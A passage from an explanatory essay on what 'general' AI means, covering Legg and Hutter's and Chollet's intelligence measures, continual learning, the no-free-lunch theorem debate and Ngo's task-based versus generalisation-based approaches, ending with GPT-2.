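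The trained players are much less general than the algorithm. A player's network stays fixed during a match, so it learns nothing from its opponent. Silver and colleagues didn't report fine-tuning the chess player on shogi. Doing so would first require replacing the parts of the network that take in the board and output the move, because the two games' boards are different sizes.

### Fixing a budget

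With unlimited time, a very simple program can learn almost any task if a computer can check whether the task has been done properly. The learner writes out every possible program, shortest first, gives each one more and more time to run, and stops when one passes the check. If any program can do the task, this method eventually finds one. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 binary digits long, so the search could take far longer than the age of the universe.

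Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that solving a hard problem given a very long time may take little intelligence, since trying vast numbers of solutions could be enough, while solving it immediately depends on experience. They took intelligence to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. The claim that a system can be trained on any task is therefore not very informative unless it specifies how much time, data or computation the training may use.

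Suppose system C can do nine of ten listed tasks but needs a million examples to learn a new one, while system D can do only three but needs a hundred examples. The table shows how many new tasks each could learn, assuming that all new tasks are equally hard and that neither system forgets anything.

| Budget | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples for each new task | None | Any |
| 1,000,000 examples for each new task | Any | Any |
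| 10,000 examples in total | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 examples in total | 1 | 10,000 |

If people can provide a million examples for every task, C and D are equally general on the learnability reading, and C has the advantage of already knowing more. With only ten thousand examples per task, D can still learn new tasks but C can't. D can also learn more tasks than C when they have to share a limited supply of examples. It could overtake C on the original list, because it needs 700 examples to learn the seven tasks it lacks, while C needs a million to learn the one it lacks.

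How fast a system learns also depends on the unit of measurement. AlphaZero learned chess very slowly by number of games, even though it overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training. During that time, 5,000 specialised processors were generating its practice games. If they worked at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million games by then, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 5,000 years.

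### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned the idea of doing well in many environments into a formula. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's "universal intelligence" is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
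- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it.

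The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra digit needed to describe an environment, so an environment that takes 10 digits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Unequal weights are necessary because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

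The formula has no term for learning, but an agent can't score well without learning, because nobody tells it which environment it is in. For example, there might be two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button gives a reward of ½ on the first turn, ¼ on the second, ⅛ on the third and so on, and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the buttons are swapped. An agent that always presses left gets a total of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, for an average of ½. An agent that starts with left and switches if it gets no reward totals 1 and ½, for an average of ¾.

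The example also shows that the formula's budget is in effect a deadline for learning that depends on the environment. An environment's rewards can't add up to more than 1, so they must eventually dwindle, and an agent that learns too slowly misses most of them.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can do well only at chess, a complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. AlphaZero's chess player would do about as badly as Deep Blue. The top score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would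 do, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might beat them, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

Nobody can compute an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces some result, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those would still be running however long we waited, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents in randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops such an estimate, since the original formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

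The length of the shortest program, K, also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of binary digits, but a difference of 20 digits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. An agent's score therefore depends on the choice of weights, even when the test includes every computable environment.

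The formula also puts no limit on how much computation an agent uses. By contrast, Pei Wang in 2019 defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition, would not meet Wang's because it has unlimited resources.

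### Chollet's measure

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or training data. Like Drexler, Chollet separates learning from competence. In his terms, AlphaZero's learning algorithm is an "intelligent system", and the chess player it produces is a "skill program" with no intelligence of its own.

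Chollet's measure begins with a *scope*, the tasks that matter to whoever is measuring and that the system can learn to a required level of skill. Each task has a value, which he says is subjective. For each task, let S be the shortest program that reaches the required level and H(S) its length, which is the same quantity as Kolmogorov complexity. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given X, so it is small if X already contains most of the information needed to produce S.

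*Priors* are the part of the solution that the learner has before training. If L₀ is the learner at the start,

priors = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

*Experience* is the relevant information that training offers, counted at each step only if it is new to the learner. If Lₜ is the learner at step t and dₜ is the data it then receives,

experience = (1 / H(S)) Σ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)], summed over all steps t

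A learner that fails to absorb a lesson has to count it again when the lesson comes round a second time.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that is still missing after training. If R is the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training examples,

difficulty = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S)

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with numbers labelled true or false. A learner is told that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "numbers above zero are true", but the next number, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled −0.1 correctly. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the simplest program that does well in training does not do well enough on new numbers.

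A task's contribution to the final measure is

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this first over the learner's possible courses of training, counting those that fail as zero, and then over all tasks in the scope.

Suppose S is 1,000 digits long. One learner starts with the equivalent of 200 digits and gets another 400 from training, so it has to supply the remaining 400 by generalising. Its priors are 0.2, its experience is 0.4 and the difficulty is 0.4, so the last part of the formula is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A slower learner takes in nothing from the first round of lessons and everything from an identical second round. Its experience is therefore 0.8, and its result is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. A program with the whole solution built in has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it scores 0 however well it does the task.

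Chollet's measure therefore gives a calculator no credit for arithmetic and Block's lookup table none for conversation, which is its clearest advantage over a list of tasks. But Chollet didn't want an absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's. He thought any measure had to start from a chosen scope, and that the tasks people care about are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. In his view, a fair comparison needs two systems with the same scope, the same required skill and similar priors, and the more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach that skill.

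### Objections to measuring efficiency

The weakest part of Chollet's measure is its treatment of priors. Every learner needs some, because data alone never determine what to expect next, as the no-free-lunch theorem shows. But Chollet conceded that measuring them fully would be impractical, and H, like K, cannot be computed. He recommended instead that tests list the priors they assume. For human priors, he relied on the theory of Core Knowledge, which holds that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. He designed his ARC puzzles to require no other priors, though he acknowledged that psychologists are not certain of the list.

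With language models, people can also disagree about where priors end and experience begins. The training text counts as experience if the learner is the untrained network, but as part of the priors if the learner is the finished model facing a new puzzle. People can therefore disagree about whether the model learned the puzzle from three examples alone or also needed most of the internet. Chollet's formula sensibly penalizes both kinds of information, but nobody can calculate how much of the puzzle's solution was in the training text.

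Chollet's formula also underestimates how much AlphaZero had to learn, because H measures a program's length and ignores its running time. The shortest program that plays perfect chess is probably quite short, since it only has to contain the rules and an instruction to examine every continuation to the end of the game, but it would take absurdly long to choose a move. AlphaZero starts with the rules and a method of searching through moves, so by the formula it has nearly the whole solution before training. Its priors for chess are close to 1 and the difficulty is close to 0, even though it needed millions of games to play well. Most of what there is to learn in chess is how to choose good moves in a reasonable time, which the formula leaves out. Chollet noted that others might want to add computing time, energy or risk to the definition.

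Another objection is that the measure, even if sound, may not matter much. An employer who will only ever need nine tasks done should choose system C over system D, and Chollet agreed that skill is the right thing to measure when people want only the specified task done. Slow learning is also less of a handicap for machines than for people, because every new surgeon has to train for years, but developers can train a system once and copy it as often as they like. If examples cost ten cents each, teaching C a new task would cost $100,000. That is far too much for one small firm that wants help with its own filing system, but a million firms that share a task would pay only ten cents each.

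Learning efficiently matters most for tasks that change before anyone can collect a million examples, or that only one user has. For common tasks that stay the same for years, a system that learns slowly but can already do many tasks may be more useful, and a buyer would learn very little from hearing that its slow learning makes it less general.

### Learning that lasts

The comparison between C and D assumed that neither forgets anything, but neural networks often do. A network's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this *catastrophic forgetting* in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. If D lost its old abilities every time it learned a new one, it could do only the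 most recent task, even after learning 10,000.

Developers usually train a model before release and don't change its weights afterward. A released model can still learn from the text of the current conversation, but this doesn't alter its weights. It might learn an office's filing rules on Monday and need to learn them again in a new conversation on Tuesday, unless someone has saved them for it. It lacks *continual learning*, the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing old ones.

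Experts disagreed in 2025 about how hard this would be to fix. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was evidence that it was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as Transformer reported.

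In March 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that AI systems still stop learning once companies deploy them. When conditions change, people have to collect new data, design the training and rebuild the model. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they proposed combining learning from observation with learning from action, under a controller that would decide what to learn and when. Systems would then direct more of their own learning and depend less on retraining.

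Others have left the weights frozen and given the system an external memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with agents based on the language model Mistral Large, which attempted each of 97 tasks four times. It compared agents with no memory to agents that could draw on stored experience, stored instruction, or a memory built by a different model, Anthropic's Sonnet.

| | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all four times |
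|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 | 3 |
| Experience | 10.3% | 16 | 3 |
| Instruction | 17.0% | 32 | 3 |
| Sonnet's memory | 28.9% | 51 | 9 |

Memory clearly helped, and instruction helped more than the agent's own experience. But neither increased the number of tasks the agent passed every time. That column can understate learning, since an agent that fails a task once and then masters it can't get four out of four, but the success rates were low anyway. The last row makes it hard to say who learned. Mistral Large did best with notes it had no part in writing, so the learning had happened elsewhere, and the improvement was in the combination of a model and a store of text.

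*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of keeping a language model up to date, including rewriting its instructions, further training on examples, training by reward, and compressing long records into a reusable form. It tested them on new subject areas, on facts that had changed since training, and on information that built up over repeated interactions. Compression made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. The paper's main conclusion is that continual learning involves more than one ability, because some changes in the world require changes to the model's weights, while others need only outside aids such as stored notes. Asking whether a system learns continually is therefore too crude a test of whether it is general.

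Continual learning is also possible in narrow systems that do only one task. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. The factory data grew to cover 25 product configurations over five years, and the models had to learn each new one without getting worse at the old ones. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and training a separate model for each configuration.

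A system also doesn't need continual learning to have a wide repertoire. Some people with severe amnesia form almost no new memories of events, yet can still hold a conversation, read and do arithmetic. On the learnability reading, what a forgetful system can learn depends on how long its memory lasts and how much it holds. Suppose C and D could learn only from the current conversation, which had room for a thousand examples. D could still learn any new task, though it would have to relearn it in the next conversation. C couldn't learn any new task, because it needs a million examples.

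## The argument that nothing can be general at every task

Under the learnability definition, a general system can learn any task in some very wide class. Several researchers cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no system could do this if the class contained every possible task. The theorem is correct, but it concerns average performance over all possible problems, most of which nobody will ever want solved.

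### The theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for the best option. They treat a problem as a function f that assigns a cost to each of a finite number of inputs, such as the length of each possible route for a delivery van. An algorithm a chooses an input, learns its cost, and uses the costs it has seen so far to choose the next input. After trying m different inputs, it has a list of m costs, d. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

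Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible function f

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a ends up with the list d when the problem is f. Since the sums are equal for every possible list, the two algorithms do equally well on average by any measure of success that depends only on the list. If one algorithm does better on some problems, it does worse on others by enough to cancel the advantage. For example, a program looking for the highest point in a landscape does no better on average, over all landscapes, by climbing than by going downhill. In most of these landscapes, the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next.

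The proof counts only the number of different inputs an algorithm tries and ignores its computing time. More importantly, the sum gives every function the same weight, as if each were equally likely to be the problem.

Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning, where the aim is to predict outputs the learner has not yet seen. Suppose there are three inputs, each with an output of 0 or 1. There are eight possible functions, which we can write as 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If the learner sees that the first output is 1, only 100, 101, 110 and 111 remain. The second output is 0 in two of these and 1 in the other two, so either guess is right for half of them. If the second output is also 1, only 110 and 111 remain, and predicting a third 1 is again no better than predicting a 0.

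In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) count the results for learners that predict all three outputs in turn. Each of the 128 possible rules for doing this gets all three predictions right for one function, two right for three functions, one right for three functions, and none right for one function. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes explains this by imagining that someone secretly rolled a die to choose each output. Knowing the results of some rolls doesn't help in guessing the others.

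### From the theorem to the impossibility of general intelligence

Blake Richards, the neuroscientist whom Byrnes was answering in *Response to Blake Richards*, gave the argument in a podcast interview. It has three steps.

1. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm outperforms all the others across all tasks.
2. Every learning algorithm is therefore good at some things and bad at others, or else mediocre at everything.
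3. Nothing can therefore be "literally good at anything", so AGI in that sense cannot exist.

The second step is slightly too strong. As Wolpert and Macready point out, the theorem allows one algorithm to do much better than another on a few problems and very slightly worse on many more. But the conclusion is right if "anything" means every possible function, since no learner can beat guessing on all of them.

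Richards said that the proof covers "all possible tasks", including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do, and that there is no such proof for the tasks people care about. He accepted that a system could be as general as a human, perhaps more so, but doubted that a single system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's latest visit. That doubt was a judgement about what engineers can achieve, and the proof doesn't support it.

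Goldfeder and colleagues argue more broadly that a definition of AGI must be both feasible and consistent. They reject definitions that cover everything computable, such as Legg and Hutter's, as infeasible because of the no-free-lunch theorem. They also reject definitions that cover less, such as those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, because they consider it inconsistent to call a system with a narrower scope general.

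The theorem is a poor objection to Legg and Hutter, whose formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Wolpert and Macready note that their result also holds for some unequal weights, such as those that stay the same when a function's outputs are shuffled among its inputs. Legg and Hutter's weights do change, because shuffling an orderly environment usually makes it more complex and so reduces its weight. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better objection. They argue that a real machine has finite energy, so it will lose to a rival that spends the same energy on fewer tasks. If a system divides energy E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A rival that prepares for only ten tasks can spend E/10 on each.

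The argument assumes that energy spent on one task does nothing for the others, which is false of skills such as reading. It also assumes that the system must prepare for every task in advance. A system that had to *do* infinitely many tasks would face a serious problem, but one that can *learn* any of them needs energy only for the tasks that come up. Someone might be able to learn any of the world's languages without having time to learn them all. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same distinction to defend their own proposal, which they say avoids the feasibility problem because it requires a system to adapt to tasks, not to be able to do them already.

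### Are humans specialised?

The other half of the dilemma depends on whether people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues say they are not, and that we think otherwise because we define generality in human terms. Evolution prepared us to survive in the physical world, so we find walking easy and chess hard, although chess turned out to be much easier than walking for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but in their view he is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since programmers can now write a stronger player without much difficulty.

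LeCun made the same argument more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. He said that human generality is "simply an illusion" and that people "suck" at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore many sequences of moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Chess is weak evidence about the range of tasks humans can learn. Carlsen's losses to computers show that his skill has a limit, but anyone who learns chess has added to the tasks they can do. Carlsen fails at chess only if passing requires playing as well as the best programs. Bats' ability to hunt by echolocation is better evidence that humans are not universal learners, because no amount of practice would let a person do it.

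Hassabis said this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. His claim was about what is possible in theory. He thinks that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He found it remarkable that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

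Goldfeder and colleagues respond that the brain's resemblance to a Turing machine is far from obvious and would not help much anyway, because people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence, since they think humans have neither.

People who make this argument are right that a theoretical ability to do a task is of little use if the task would take too long. Magnus Carlsen could follow a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper and play the same moves it would. But if the program examined 100 million positions before moving, and he needed ten seconds for each, his first move would take more than thirty years.

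The fact that any system can handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions proves less than proponents of the argument suggest. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions that take n yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output, and a memory of b bits can hold at most 2ᵇ of them. With 60 inputs, a system would need more than 10¹⁸ bits of memory to be able to hold any possible function. The share that any person, chimpanzee or calculator can handle is therefore practically zero, so it can't be used to judge whether one of them is more general than another.

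### Real tasks are not a random sample

The most common reply to the theorem is that the tasks people face have patterns that most functions lack. Even a slight pattern can make learning possible. In the case with three inputs, suppose the world never produces 010 or 101, the two functions whose outputs change twice. If the other six are equally likely, a learner who always guesses that the next output will equal the last one will on average get two thirds of the second and third outputs right, while a learner who always guesses the opposite will get one third right.

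The same change helps with searching. Suppose the aim is to find an output of 1 by looking at two inputs. With all eight functions, looking at any two inputs works for six of them. With only six functions, looking at the first and third inputs works for five, while looking at the first and second works for four.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that few sets of functions meet the theorem's condition. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms have the same average performance only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling a function's outputs among its inputs always gives a function in the set. The set of six functions above is not closed, because it contains 001 but not 010. With three inputs and two possible outputs, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed, and with four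 inputs only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed.

Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems people face are certainly not uniformly distributed, but that this alone doesn't justify choosing any particular algorithm. The algorithm has to suit the patterns in those problems. If the world instead left out 000 and 111, the rule that did well above would be right for only one third of its guesses, and the opposite rule for two thirds.

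Wolpert later applied this to a standard practice of testing learning algorithms on data they were not trained on and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that keeping the *worst* one would work just as well unless we assume something about how the problems are related to the algorithms, and that nobody has stated this assumption formally.

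Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he has put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Treating all functions as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept that assumption. They compare the dispute to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. This is a real philosophical problem, but it applies to all learning from experience, including medicine and cooking, so it gives us no special reason to doubt that AI can be general.

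They defend a weaker result that doesn't involve an average. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such learner does well, so no learner of this kind is universal. But many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions about the problem, and people can change the assumptions from one use to the next. AlphaZero's algorithm resembles these, because its designers gave it the rules of each game.

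When people supply the right assumptions for each task, some of the algorithm's generality comes from them. A self-directed system that has to choose its own assumptions from experience is again learning from data alone, so there must be situations in which it does badly and another learner would do well.

### Building the specialist

Byrnes accepts that a system may be bad at folding proteins, but thinks it could still be good at building another system that folds them. He thinks the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young man, might well have built one if given thirty years, a cluster of computers and all the scientific literature on the subject. Von Neumann might also have built a robot to direct traffic if he had a robotics laboratory and money to hire technicians, or a factory for new materials if he had land and staff. These three jobs have little in common, but designing and building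 a system for each draws on many of the same abilities.

Even if von Neumann was hopeless at writing advertisements, Byrnes says, an AI like him could train another AI to resemble David Ogilvy, a famous advertising executive, and ask it for help. Richards had raised a similar possibility, comparing such a system to a society of specialists, and wondered whether it would count as an AGI, which Byrnes was certain it would.

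Richards also considered a "master AI that programs other AIs", in a passage quoted in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*. He doubted that a system very good at programming would also be good at manipulating people. The post replies that language models already showed strong potential for both writing code and persuading people.

Byrnes's reply counters Richards's prediction, but the theorem still applies. Building a system to do a task is also a task, and no builder could succeed for every possible function. The reply depends on the problems people want solved having enough in common for a good builder to reuse its experience. Byrnes thinks they do, and that the theorem has almost nothing to do with AGI. He points out that the theorem would allow a single system to do the work of all the world's researchers a thousand times faster than they can.

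### Generality as a matter of degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also accept that humans are not universal learners. They write that generality "admits of degrees" in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but people have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they built. Our ancestors needed nothing more complicated than a spear, so evolution can't have given us the knowledge to build these machines.

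Yudkowsky has suggested that "general intelligence" should be short for "significantly more generally applicable intelligence", which makes the term comparative. He compares humans with chimpanzees. People can learn far more kinds of task than chimpanzees can, and a chess program that beats every human is no evidence against that claim. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it.

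Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define generality formally or say how to measure it. This doesn't matter much in easy cases. Deep Blue could play only chess, while the methods behind AlphaGo also worked for chess and Atari games, so those methods are more general however we weight the games. Comparisons are harder when each system can learn something that the other can't. We would then have to decide which tasks count for more, and people could mean different things by "more general".

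### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace the goal of AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect the best results to come from specialized systems, and say that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

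This is a version of the learnability reading without the word "general". It avoids the theorem by excluding useless tasks, as Richards and Byrnes also do, but someone still has to say which tasks are useful. Ranking systems by how fast they learn raises the same problem, because if one learns languages faster and another learns surgery faster, we have to decide how much each task matters.

Their disagreement with Byrnes is therefore partly about words. Byrnes would call a system an AGI if it could build a specialist for any useful task, and such a system might also meet their definition. They do disagree with Hassabis about whether people should be called general, but neither side thinks humans can learn everything in practice.

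LeCun's own account of intelligence also emphasises learning. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he sees intelligence in the ability to solve new problems without prior training. If the theorem is relevant here, it is because such a system needs good assumptions from somewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and think a model of how the world works could supply them.

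### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove that claims of generality mean nothing unless they specify which tasks they cover and how often each comes up. His definition of AGI depends on a family of tasks, a probability distribution μ over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computation and other resources. To qualify, a system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer and robustness. It has breadth if it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching the pass mark on a task drawn at random from μ.

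His first theorem is that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, then puts all the probability on one or the other. It assumes only that performance varies between tasks. The theorem is correct but not very surprising, since an examiner who tests only chess will judge AlphaZero's chess player differently from one who tests only Go.

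Another theorem concerns small changes in the distribution. If there is any task the system fails, we can make a new distribution

μ′ = (1 − η)μ + η × (the failed task)

which gives the failed task an extra share η of the probability. If η is greater than δ, the system no longer has breadth. Majumdar describes the necessary change as "arbitrarily small", but the proof doesn't show this. Suppose the system may fail 5% of the time. If it fails none of the tasks that μ includes, η has to exceed 5%, and if it already fails 3% of the time, η has to exceed about 2%. Only a system right at the limit could lose its breadth through an arbitrarily small change.

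One of his results on robustness is wrong as stated. He allows a system's performance to drop on a share δ of tasks when someone alters them slightly, but then argues that a drop on any positive share of tasks breaks the guarantee, which follows only if δ is zero.

Majumdar also argues that no computer program could examine any system's code and always decide correctly whether the system is an AGI. His argument uses Rice's theorem, which rules out such a program for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. But the theorem applies to programs with no time limit, and Majumdar's systems have a budget. If the list of tasks were finite and each had a fixed time limit, an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them. Even where no method works for every system, it may still be possible to settle the question for a particular one.

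Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without a stated distribution are undefined rather than false. He also calls forecasts of AGI category errors, but a forecaster can avoid this error by specifying the tasks and budget. His theorems don't show that a system can't be general over a fixed family of tasks, however large, because several of them assume that the system fails at least one task.

### Which versions of the learnability reading survive

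The theorem refutes the claims that one system could learn every possible function better than chance from a few examples and that one learner could be the best at everything. It leaves open Hassabis's claim that a system could learn anything computable with unlimited time, memory and data, because the theorem is about outputs the learner hasn't seen. In the three-input case, a learner with enough data would see all three outputs and wouldn't have to guess any of them.

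Saying that a general system can learn any task is too strong, even if we count only tasks that people can state clearly and check. In Yudkowsky's example, someone chooses a long random string of characters and publishes its hash, and the task is to name the string. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute from the string but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program with the string stored in it can do the task immediately, but a far more capable learner without access to the string could not.

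Generality can still be defined as the ability to learn tasks if the definition specifies the class of tasks, the resources a system may use to learn them, and the help that people may give. The class can include tasks that no human can do, and far more tasks than any existing system can do. It can't include every task, so a system that fails at a task outside the class may still be general in the sense its builders claimed.

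## Transfer to new tasks, and collections of specialised systems

An AI system may do a task well because developers trained it on that task, or because it can apply what it learned from other tasks. In *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo calls the first the *task-based* approach and the second the *generalisation-based* approach. He compares the task-based approach to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, but someone has to design a way to apply it to each job. A generalisation-based system can take on a new task with little or no training on it. Ngo uses "AGI" for systems that generalise well enough to match people at a wide range of tasks, including some with little data to learn from, such as running a company. He regards the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because people can count tasks in different ways.

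Suppose system E can do 100 tasks because developers trained it on each of them, and system F can do the same 100 after training on only 20. F may be able to do a 101st task at once, but E can't until someone trains it on that task. Neither the repertoire reading nor the learnability reading captures this difference. The two systems have identical repertoires, and they may also be equal on the learnability reading, if developers could train either one to do anything else given enough examples.

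Defining generality as the ability to learn any task comes closer to requiring transfer if the system gets only a few examples of each new task, but a system can learn quickly without transferring anything. If a network that starts from random weights needs 100 examples to learn a task, and one already trained on other tasks also needs 100, the earlier training didn't help. If the trained network needs only ten, transfer has saved 90% of the examples.

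### The chief executive

Ngo expected the task-based approach to go a long way wherever data are plentiful. He thought it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He argued that the job of chief executive is different:

1. A chief executive's tasks, such as setting strategy, hiring and writing speeches, depend on the company's industry, size, culture and rivals, and on how these will change over decades.
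2. These circumstances involve so much of the world that developers can't produce enough training data by simulating them, as they do for games.
3. Real data are scarce too. There are few chief executives, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks.
4. People become good chief executives with little further training, by reusing skills that they owe to evolution and childhood.
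5. AI will therefore probably learn to do the job by generalising from other tasks before anyone manages to train it on the job directly.

The first premise applies more to strategy than to speeches, because there are enough speeches to train on. The second premise is plausible for a whole company, though developers could simulate parts of the job, such as a negotiation.

The third premise is strong if "data" means the experience of chief executives. If 50,000 companies each recorded one major decision a week, they would need almost 400 years to record a billion, and the results of many decisions would take years to appear. Memoirs, annual reports and business-school case studies provide much more data, but a system that learned to run a company from these would be transferring what it learned by reading about decisions to the task of making them.

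The fourth premise understates how much people learn at work, since most chief executives have had long careers. Even so, 20 years of full-time work is about 40,000 hours, and one lesson a minute would be only 2.4 million lessons. Ngo also considered whether human intelligence needed some special feature of our ancestors' environment, such as people competing to outwit each other. He thought developers could recreate most such features in training.

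He concluded only that generalisation would probably succeed first, and allowed that an enormous engineering effort might succeed by training a system directly on the job. The argument also assumes that one system has to do the whole job.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Ngo's main examples of generalisation in AI were two of OpenAI's language models. Before them, researchers usually trained a language system on labelled examples of a single task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called such systems "narrow experts" and doubted that developers could produce a generalist by adding tasks one at a time. A system typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to learn one task well, so a generalist might need training on hundreds or thousands of tasks, while the two most ambitious projects had used 10 and 17 tasks.

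"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" proposed that a model could learn tasks from ordinary text. A system for a single task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same paragraph might need to be translated or summarised. Language can express the task as well as the input and output. For example, a web page that quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English contains a small example of translation, and a model that has learned something about translating will predict the page better.

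Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million web pages and trained models of four sizes to predict the text. They then tested the models on other tasks without further training, which researchers call the *zero-shot* setting. The largest model, GPT-2, had about 1.5 billion weights.

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets that measure how well a model predicts text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models*, it outperformed models trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books on those kinds of text. Radford and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia page from its training data. But they had trained GPT-2 to predict text, so these results mainly show transfer to new kinds of text. On the eighth dataset, which presents sentences in shuffled order, it did much worse than earlier systems.

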